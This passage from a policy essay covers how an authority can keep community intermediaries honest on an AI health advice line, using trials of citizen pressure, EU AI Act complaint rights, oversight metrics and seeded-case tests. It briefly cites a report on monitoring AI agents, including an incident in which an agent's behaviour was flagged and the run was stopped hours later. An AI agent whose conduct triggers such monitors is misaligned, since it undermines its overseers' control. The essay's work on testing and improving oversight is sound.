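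An authority should therefore expect an intermediary to use up any vague allowance. If the authority provides $2,000 a month for interviews and lets the intermediary keep a tenth for "community costs", the intermediary will probably take the full $200 every month. Reimbursing costs against receipts would be safer. The authority should also tell callers, in their own language, that the service is free and that the intermediary may not accept gifts, because people used to paying a go-between may not think of the payment as a bribe.

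### What an intermediary in AI oversight could capture

The advice line's intermediary has no seeds to hand out but still controls things people want, such as attention to their complaints. An intermediary who belongs to a large family or a particular congregation could write up its members' complaints in detail and give everyone else's a single line. If both groups complain about the same things, the earlier checks for filtering by subject would not reveal this. The authority would have to compare the people who complained with the people quoted in the reports.

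Corrections are also valuable, so an intermediary who chooses which callers get them could favour friends. Suppose 400 callers a month dispute an answer, and the intermediary picks the 20 whom clinicians have time to phone. If 40 of the 400 are the intermediary's friends or relatives, a random draw would include about two of them on average, and the chance of it including eight or more is below one in 2,000. Finding eight among the 20 would not prove favouritism, because the friends might have been sicker. But the authority could remove the temptation by having a clinician rank the urgent cases and drawing lots among the rest.

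Control over who speaks for the community may be the intermediary's most valuable private gain. If the intermediary nominates the panel that settles disputes over values, nine of their allies could choose the rule for every caller. The panel might hold regular, well-attended meetings and still represent one family's views. There may be a similar problem in Sierra Leone's chiefdoms, where Acemoglu (2013) and his co-authors found that measured social capital, roughly the strength of trust and community ties, was higher where chiefs had fewer rivals, although these places were less developed. They argue that the chiefs had captured the local civil society organisations. The authority should therefore draw panel members by lot from the callers and not treat a busy community association as proof that people can speak freely.

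The Indonesian calculation offers little reassurance here. If a village head's cousin gets insurance that she should not have, the loss is limited to one family's benefit, whereas an intermediary who reports a cousin's opinion as the community's may lead the overseers to change the answers that every caller receives.

An authority could detect favouritism by copying the Ugandan lottery. If two finalists for the post score about equally, the authority can ask each to list the people they know well, then draw lots between them. Someone outside the advice line keeps the two lists and later checks whether the winner's contacts get more corrections than the loser's. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Uganda, the authority would need about 190 callers who know only the winner and as many who know only the loser. Few small communities have that many, so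 this works best for an authority that hires several intermediaries and can combine their results.

### Does pressure from users work?

A direct channel could reduce capture by letting overseers hear what the intermediary left out. An intermediary who knew about the channel would also have less reason to leave things out. The evidence on whether such pressure works comes mainly from Uganda, where researchers gave patients information about their clinics' service and encouraged them to demand better.

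Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson reported in *Power to the People* (2009) that deaths of children under five fell by about a third in the first of these trials. According to VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?*, the trial covered 50 rural health centres, and communities were randomly chosen to receive information about their centre. In such trials, citizens might learn how often staff fail to turn up or medicines run out, and how their centre compares with others.

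In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) repeated the programme as closely as they could at 187 health centres and followed 7,288 households. Facilitators gave each community a report card on its centre and held meetings that drew about 100 people on average. Residents and staff each wrote an action plan, then met to agree on a joint one. The facilitators returned every six months to check progress.

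After 20 months, Raffler and colleagues found no effect on child deaths, other measures of health or how often people used the centres. Care improved slightly. The centres with the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of key drugs, and their patients were 2.3 points more likely to say staff had explained the diagnosis clearly. But residents did not monitor the staff more than before, so pressure from patients probably did not cause these improvements. The researchers think the staff responded directly to the information and the meetings.

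They offer several explanations for the lack of pressure. Patients had no power to punish or reward the staff, and could not tell whether the clinic or the government that supplied it was to blame for a drug shortage, which gave the staff an easy excuse. Fewer than 20 per cent of households in the programme villages had heard of the meetings. That may not matter much, since a hundred active residents might have been enough, and attendance at the meetings in the 2009 trial was also a small fraction of the community.

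The effect on the quality of care was nearly twice as large where local government health officials attended the meetings. These officials could discipline the staff, so their presence may have mattered more than the patients'. But their attendance wasn't randomized, and they may have gone where the staff were already more willing to improve.

Timing may also help explain the difference between the two trials. Ugandan children's health improved a great deal in the ten years between them, which left fewer deaths that better basic care could prevent. In the later trial, the programme did reduce child deaths in the areas where they had been most common at the start. Raffler and colleagues found the same broad pattern in similar trials in other countries, with larger effects where health was worse, but a handful of trials in different places cannot establish the cause.

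For the advice line, a complaints number and an annual public meeting may therefore not achieve much. The people who receive the complaints need the power to act on them. Callers also need to know who is responsible for what. Otherwise, the intermediary can blame the overseers for not acting on a complaint that never reached them, and the overseers can blame the software for a rule they wrote themselves.

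### Building the direct channel

A direct channel between people who speak different languages used to be expensive, because the overseers needed someone to translate every message, and that person was often the intermediary. Language models can now translate most written complaints adequately, so the intermediary no longer has to be the only one who can translate them.

A direct channel for the advice line could work as follows:

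1. At the end of every conversation, the system offers to send a written or spoken message to the overseers, and reads the offer aloud to callers who cannot read.
2. A language model or an outside translator translates the message. The intermediary does not see it unless the caller agrees.
3. A named overseer replies within five working days, says what will change or why nothing will, and identifies who made the decision.
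4. Complaints about the intermediary go to an official outside the overseers' chain of command, who can order an investigation.
5. Each month, the overseers phone ten callers chosen at random, with an outside interpreter, so that they also hear from people who would never complain.

The channel can expose a pattern even if only a few people use it. Suppose the intermediary drops the complaints of 40 callers, and each of them has a one-in-ten chance of writing to the overseers directly. The chance that none of them writes is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5 per cent. If the intermediary drops only one family's complaint, the chance that the overseers never hear of it is 90 per cent. The channel therefore protects large groups much better than it protects an unpopular household, which is why the monthly calls should be random.

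The calculation also holds only if callers decide independently. An intermediary who feels threatened could deter many callers at once by telling everyone that the authority traces the messages, much as powerful chiefs may have obstructed the committees in Sierra Leone. If messages through the direct channel suddenly stop in one district, the authority should send someone there to ask why.

A popular direct channel could also make the intermediary's job pointless, or flood the overseers with messages they don't understand. If the caller agrees, the overseers can read a message first and then ask the intermediary to explain it. The intermediary still provides knowledge of the community but no longer decides whether the overseers hear the complaint.

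### Complaint and explanation rights in the EU AI Act

European law gives affected people two routes of their own. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act may complain to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act's rules on AI systems. The regulator must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the person to a decision or a remedy. Because the article covers only breaches of the Act, the son could use it if the authority had ignored a duty under the Act, but not merely because the system was too blunt with his mother.

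Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation from the deployer of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This applies to decisions based on most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right may have little practical effect until the postponed rules for those systems apply in December 2027.

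If an emergency service placed a man low in the queue because of an AI triage score, he could probably ask for such an explanation. The woman who asked the advice line about her symptoms probably could not, because general health information is not on the list and nobody made a decision about her. The authority could still promise callers an explanation in its own rules.

Neither article says who should help a person who cannot write to a regulator in the regulator's language. If the only help is the authority's own intermediary, a complaint about that intermediary may never reach the regulator. The authority could pay an independent advice charity to help callers with such complaints, and include the charity's number in the privacy notice.

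### Term limits, published decisions and rivals

A term limit restricts how long one person can build up favours. The authority could allow one renewal of the intermediary's three-year contract. None of the experiments above tested such a limit, and it has clear drawbacks. Callers may take years to trust someone, a small community may have only two or three suitable people, and an intermediary in a final term has less reason to care about reappointment. A three-month overlap would let the old intermediary introduce the new one to callers who agree to it. The limit should also apply to panel members, or the same families could keep control through the panel.

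Publishing decisions lets callers see who benefits. Every three months, the authority could list how many complaints it received from each district and age group, how many led to a correction and how long people waited. It should merge small groups so that neighbours cannot identify anyone. Bandiera and colleagues similarly recommend that aid programmes tell poor households what they are entitled to and make offers in public, which would make it harder for agents to quietly favour their friends.

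Publishing an intermediary's performance scores may have little effect if the authority cannot replace the intermediary with a competitor. Grossman and Michelitch (2018) worked with a Ugandan civil society organisation that scored how well politicians in 20 district governments did their jobs. It published every politician's scores but presented them to constituents only for a randomly chosen group. Those politicians improved, but only where they faced serious competition for their seats, and even there, public services did not get better.

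Competition between intermediaries can limit private gain. Bandiera and colleagues suggest that the Ugandan agents could extract favours partly because farmers had nobody else in the community to go to. The authority could train the runner-up for the post, employ them one day a week, and let callers choose between the two. Unlike hiring two reporters with opposed views, this is meant to give callers an alternative. At seven or eight hours a week, the second post would add about 30 hours of work a month.

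But rivals with overlapping powers can make things worse. Voors and colleagues cite research in which new elected councils worked alongside traditional leaders, and the overlap may have encouraged both to take more because each knew the other would take whatever was left. The two intermediaries should therefore not share a budget or a stock of callbacks. Their pay also should not depend on how many callers choose them, because they might then promise faster corrections in return for loyalty.

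## Testing whether the arrangement works

Checks on translation and filtering each test one part of the arrangement. An authority can have an accurate intermediary, a direct channel and a second person for callers to turn to, and still correct very few of the answers that harm callers. For the whole arrangement to work, somebody has to notice and report an answer that callers would judge harmful, and the overseers have to understand what was wrong and fix it. Mistaken complaints also have to be few enough that the overseers keep reading complaints.

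### Measures that mislead

The easiest figures to collect are poor measures of whether the arrangement works. Satisfaction surveys leave out callers who gave up on the service, and overseers can be content with inaccurate reports, as the California clinicians were with their ad hoc interpreters.

An override count includes both good and bad overrides. Suppose two overseers each override 50 answers in a month, and callers would have judged 60 of that month's answers harmful. The first overseer corrects 45 of the 60 and changes five good answers, while the second corrects ten and changes 40 good ones. Paperwork can also lower the count. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand if they think they cannot justify changing it.

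Having a reviewer in place does not prove that oversight works. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers with responsibility but no means of preventing harm create an illusion of control. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that the overseers have been trained and that a stop button exists, but not that anyone would press it at the right moment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the alternative of watching people oversee a system for a set time and counting the problems they detect and correctly override. This costs much more than a checklist audit, and the results may not hold in another setting.

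Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer needs four things to be effective: the power to change the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the risk and the remedy, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. The knowledge may be partly social and cultural. On the advice line, the intermediary has most of that knowledge and the overseers have most of the power. Each could pass an individual assessment, yet harmful answers could still go uncorrected because communication between them failed.

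### Detection, false alarms and intervention

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. With callers' judgement as the standard, the advice line needs three rates:

- The *detection rate* is the share of harmful answers that reach the overseers as a problem.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable answers that reach them as a problem.
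- The *intervention rate* is the share of detected harmful answers that the overseers correct in a way that removes the harm.

Because most answers are acceptable, even a false-alarm rate that looks low can give the overseers more false reports than correct ones. If 100 of 2,000 weekly answers are harmful and the detection rate is 60 per cent, the overseers receive about 60 correct reports. A false-alarm rate of 10 per cent adds 190 false reports, so fewer than a quarter of all reports are correct. A rate of 2 per cent adds only 38, so about three in five are correct.

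Speed matters too. The seminar report by Langer and colleagues proposes time to resolution as one measure, but the authority should also time each step separately. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took 2.5 hours to stop the run, so faster detection would have saved very little time.

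Deciding what counts as a false alarm is difficult. Under Martha's Rule, patients, families and staff in English hospitals can request an urgent review if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) records 13,481 calls in 19 months, 72 per cent of them through the route for families and carers. Only 32 per cent of all calls concerned acute deterioration, and 58 per cent of those led to a transfer or a change in treatment.

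Two-thirds of the calls were false alarms by a strict standard. Of these, 37 per cent raised a different clinical concern, such as a delayed test, and another 37 per cent were about communication. A family that calls because nobody will explain the treatment has a real complaint, even though the scheme was mainly meant to find other kinds of problems.

The calls also revealed problems that the hospitals' automatic early warning scores had missed. Staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls, and in 81 per cent of these cases it would not have triggered a review. Of the calls in those cases, 69 per cent led to a transfer or a change in treatment. The figures can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because they leave out patients who got worse without anyone calling. NHS England also advises caution in using them to compare the calls with the scores.

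### Working through the chain

Suppose callers complain about 40 per cent of the answers that harm them, the intermediary passes on 70 per cent of those complaints, and the overseers correct 60 per cent of the problems reported to them. The overseers would then correct about 17 per cent of the harmful answers (0.40 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.168).

| Link | Rate now | Harms corrected if this rate alone rises by 10 points | Harms corrected if this rate alone reaches 100% |
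|---|---|---|---|
| Callers speak up | 40% | 21% | 42% |
| The intermediary passes it on | 70% | 19% | 24% |
| The overseers correct it | 60% | 20% | 28% |

Improving the weakest step would raise the total most. A messenger who made no errors would raise it to only 24 per cent, while an ordinary one who persuaded callers to report 60 per cent of harms instead of 40 would raise it to 25. The authority should therefore be wary of spending its whole budget on perfecting the reports.

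American health insurance shows how rarely people may challenge decisions that affect them. Private Medicare Advantage plans, which mostly cover older people, often require approval before treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those they reconsidered. Appeals therefore changed only about 9 per cent of all denials. Some of the reversed denials may have been reasonable at first, because the original request lacked documents, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But the share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6 per cent at one insurer to 19.9 per cent at another, so the appeal rate is not fixed.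 Appeals were still rare in KFF's newer brief, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*.

Raising one rate can lower the next. People who need encouragement to call may have vaguer complaints, which are harder to pass on and fix. If 60 per cent spoke up but the other two rates fell to 60 and 50 per cent, the advice line would correct 18 per cent of harms, hardly more than before.

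A second way to find errors makes the chain less likely to fail. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error checks in the main American food aid programme. When the AI missed some errors of the kinds it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target by reviewing only the cases it flagged, and 25 did so by adding ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases. When it caught every such error, the counts rose only to 21 and 27. On the advice line, the overseers' monthly calls to random callers serve the same purpose as the ordinary reviews.

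### A trial with seeded cases

The rates in this chain are invented, so an authority needs to measure its own. It can use *seeded cases*, which testers mix in with real work and whose correct result they already know. Pistillo and colleagues give two American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose contents they do not know. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to seed flawed work by AI agents in the same way and count the flaws that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. They found no published test of those reviewers. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them.

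The planted complaints that test for filtering end with the intermediary's report. Here each case continues until the overseers decide:

1. Testers write realistic conversations, some with harmful answers and some with acceptable ones, along with the complaints that callers might make. No real caller receives the answers.
2. A panel of nine callers, chosen by lot for each batch of cases, privately judges every answer and says what would put it right. The intermediaries and overseers do not see these judgements.
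3. A lottery decides which advice lines work with an intermediary. On the others, the overseers receive machine-translated complaints through the direct channel.
4. Testers submit the same mix of cases to both groups over ten weeks and answer any questions as the caller would.
5. A harmful case counts as a success if the overseers choose a remedy within five working days and the panel accepts it without knowing which group it came from. Testers then withdraw the case before the change affects anyone.

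The comparison group keeps its direct channel because translation software alone may solve many problems. Without that channel, researchers would credit the intermediary with improvements that the software could have produced.

Suppose the overseers correct 50 per cent of the harmful cases without an intermediary, and the authority wants to know whether an intermediary raises this to 65 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise, with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive if there is no difference, each group needs

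(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 167 harmful cases

The acceptable cases, which measure false alarms, come on top of these.

This number would be enough if every case were independent, but intermediaries differ in skill, so each one's results will tend to be alike. The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different people) to 1 (identical). If it is 0.05 and each intermediary handles 20 harmful cases, the trial needs 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many harmful cases, or about 326 per group. The comparison group needs the same increase because each line's overseers also have their own habits.

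| Harmful cases per intermediary | Multiplier | Harmful cases per group | Intermediaries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45 | 243 | 25 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 326 | 17 |
| 40 | 2.95 | 493 | 13 |

Giving each intermediary more cases reduces the number of intermediaries needed, but by less and less, and that number never falls below nine. The correlation of 0.05 is a guess. If it were 0.10, a trial with 20 cases per intermediary would need 25 intermediaries instead of 17, so a pilot should estimate the correlation first.

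An authority with a single advice line cannot run this trial alone. It could join with others, or it could randomly assign 167 harmful cases to go through its intermediary and 167 to bypass them. This smaller trial would show only whether this one person helps. It would probably understate the benefit, because overseers who have learned from the intermediary's notes will also use that knowledge on the cases that bypass the intermediary.

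Seeded complaints also don't test whether callers report harm, because the testers always do. If real callers report 40 per cent of harms, and the share of complaints that lead to a correction rises from 50 to 65 per cent in the trial, the advice line corrects 26 per cent of all harms instead of 20. Interviewers should ask randomly chosen callers in both groups whether an answer harmed them and whether they told anyone, because an intermediary might make callers more or less willing to speak up.

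The measured rates will probably look better than the true ones because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, people behave differently when they suspect a test. This should distort the comparison between the groups less than the rates themselves.

The trial should record what overseers noticed separately from what they did, because an overseer who notices a harmful answer and leaves it alone needs different help from one who never noticed. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated teaching videos, then saw an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The raters' stated agreement with the scores could be used to tell a planted error from a sound score 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. The researchers separately analysed whether the raters moved their own scores towards the planted ones.

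A good test result also stops being reliable when the system changes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of face recognition, found that stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but reviewers' detection rate for the remaining ones fell by more than half. The detection rate also differed between algorithms that were about equally accurate. A better language model could likewise give fewer harmful answers on the advice line but make the remaining ones harder to spot. Repeating the test after each major update need not take many cases. About 33 harmful cases before the update and 33 after would usually reveal a fall in the detection rate from 65 to 32 per cent on one advice line.

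### When the standard is in dispute

The trial's most questionable assumption is that the panel's judgement is correct. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, and that in hindsight people can justify almost any form of oversight as the best possible. The authority should therefore decide how it will handle disputes before the first case goes out.

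The panel will sometimes disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Dong and colleagues left out planted errors on which their experts had no clear consensus. Doing the same when testing the advice line would hide differences in values, as dropping disputed questions could have done in the Rwandan study. The authority could instead classify an answer as harmful if at least seven of the nine members call it harmful, acceptable if at most two do, and contested otherwise.

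When members disagree about a case, success has to be measured differently. Suppose five members say the system should not have mentioned cancer to the 62-year-old woman while she was alone, and four say they would have wanted to know. The overseers succeed if they estimate the split to within one member and offer callers a choice. If they believe only one member objected, the report has failed, even if they happen to choose a good rule.

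The panel may also want something unlawful, or something that harms people outside its majority. Seven members might say a son should receive his mother's results without her permission. The intermediary should report this accurately and score well for it, but the panel cannot waive the mother's right to privacy. The overseers should explain what they cannot do and offer the closest lawful alternative, such as asking each caller to name a relative. An independent lawyer should identify such cases before the trial starts, so overseers cannot raise a new legal objection after seeing a result they dislike. If a rule mainly affects a small group, such as unmarried women asking about contraception, the authority should also report that group's judgements separately.

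The most awkward result is a report that the overseers understand but reject. Suppose the intermediary accurately reports 100 objections over values, and the overseers accept 20, misunderstand ten, and understand but reject 70. Better reporting could change the decision only on the ten they misunderstood. The authority should count the 70 separately, both as successes for the intermediary and as harms that, by the callers' standard, remain uncorrected. It should also publish how many of the rejections relied on law or evidence of danger, and how many on the overseers' own preferences. Rejections based on preferences should go to the panel that settles disputes over values. To check that the overseers understood, the trial can use teach-back, in which they explain the objections in their own words and the panel judges their answers.

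### Changing the role or ending it

An inconclusive trial is not a reason to dismiss anyone. With 326 harmful cases in each group, a measured gain of 5 percentage points would be compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16. The authority could extend the trial, or keep the post for another year if callers value it and the cost is modest.

When the results are clearer, the right change depends on the problem they show. If callers rarely speak up, the intermediary should spend less time on reports and more on visits and phone calls. If the overseers receive accurate complaints and do nothing, the authority should give the panel or the intermediary more power, because a second intermediary would only produce more reports that the overseers ignore. If detection rises but additional false alarms delay urgent complaints, the intermediary should group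 minor complaints together.

The authority should end the role if the direct channel and the system's own questions to callers correct roughly as many harms without an intermediary as with one, including harms to people who seldom complain. It should set the largest acceptable shortfall in advance, such as 5 points, and run a trial large enough to rule out a bigger one. It should also end the role if callers hide more from the overseers because of the intermediary and replacing that person does not help. In either case, the direct channel should stay open, and the outgoing intermediary should finish the complaints they have promised to pursue.

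Sometimes neither arrangement will be good enough. Gaube and colleagues leave open what to do when meaningful oversight is not achievable, and the seminar report notes that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a value judgement. The callers' panel and the overseers could agree on a threshold before the trial, such as correcting at least half of the advice line's serious harms within a day. If the advice line cannot meet the threshold even with an intermediary, the authority should withdraw the function that causes those harms. The system could then still tell a caller how soon to see a doctor, while a nurse who speaks the caller's language explains why.
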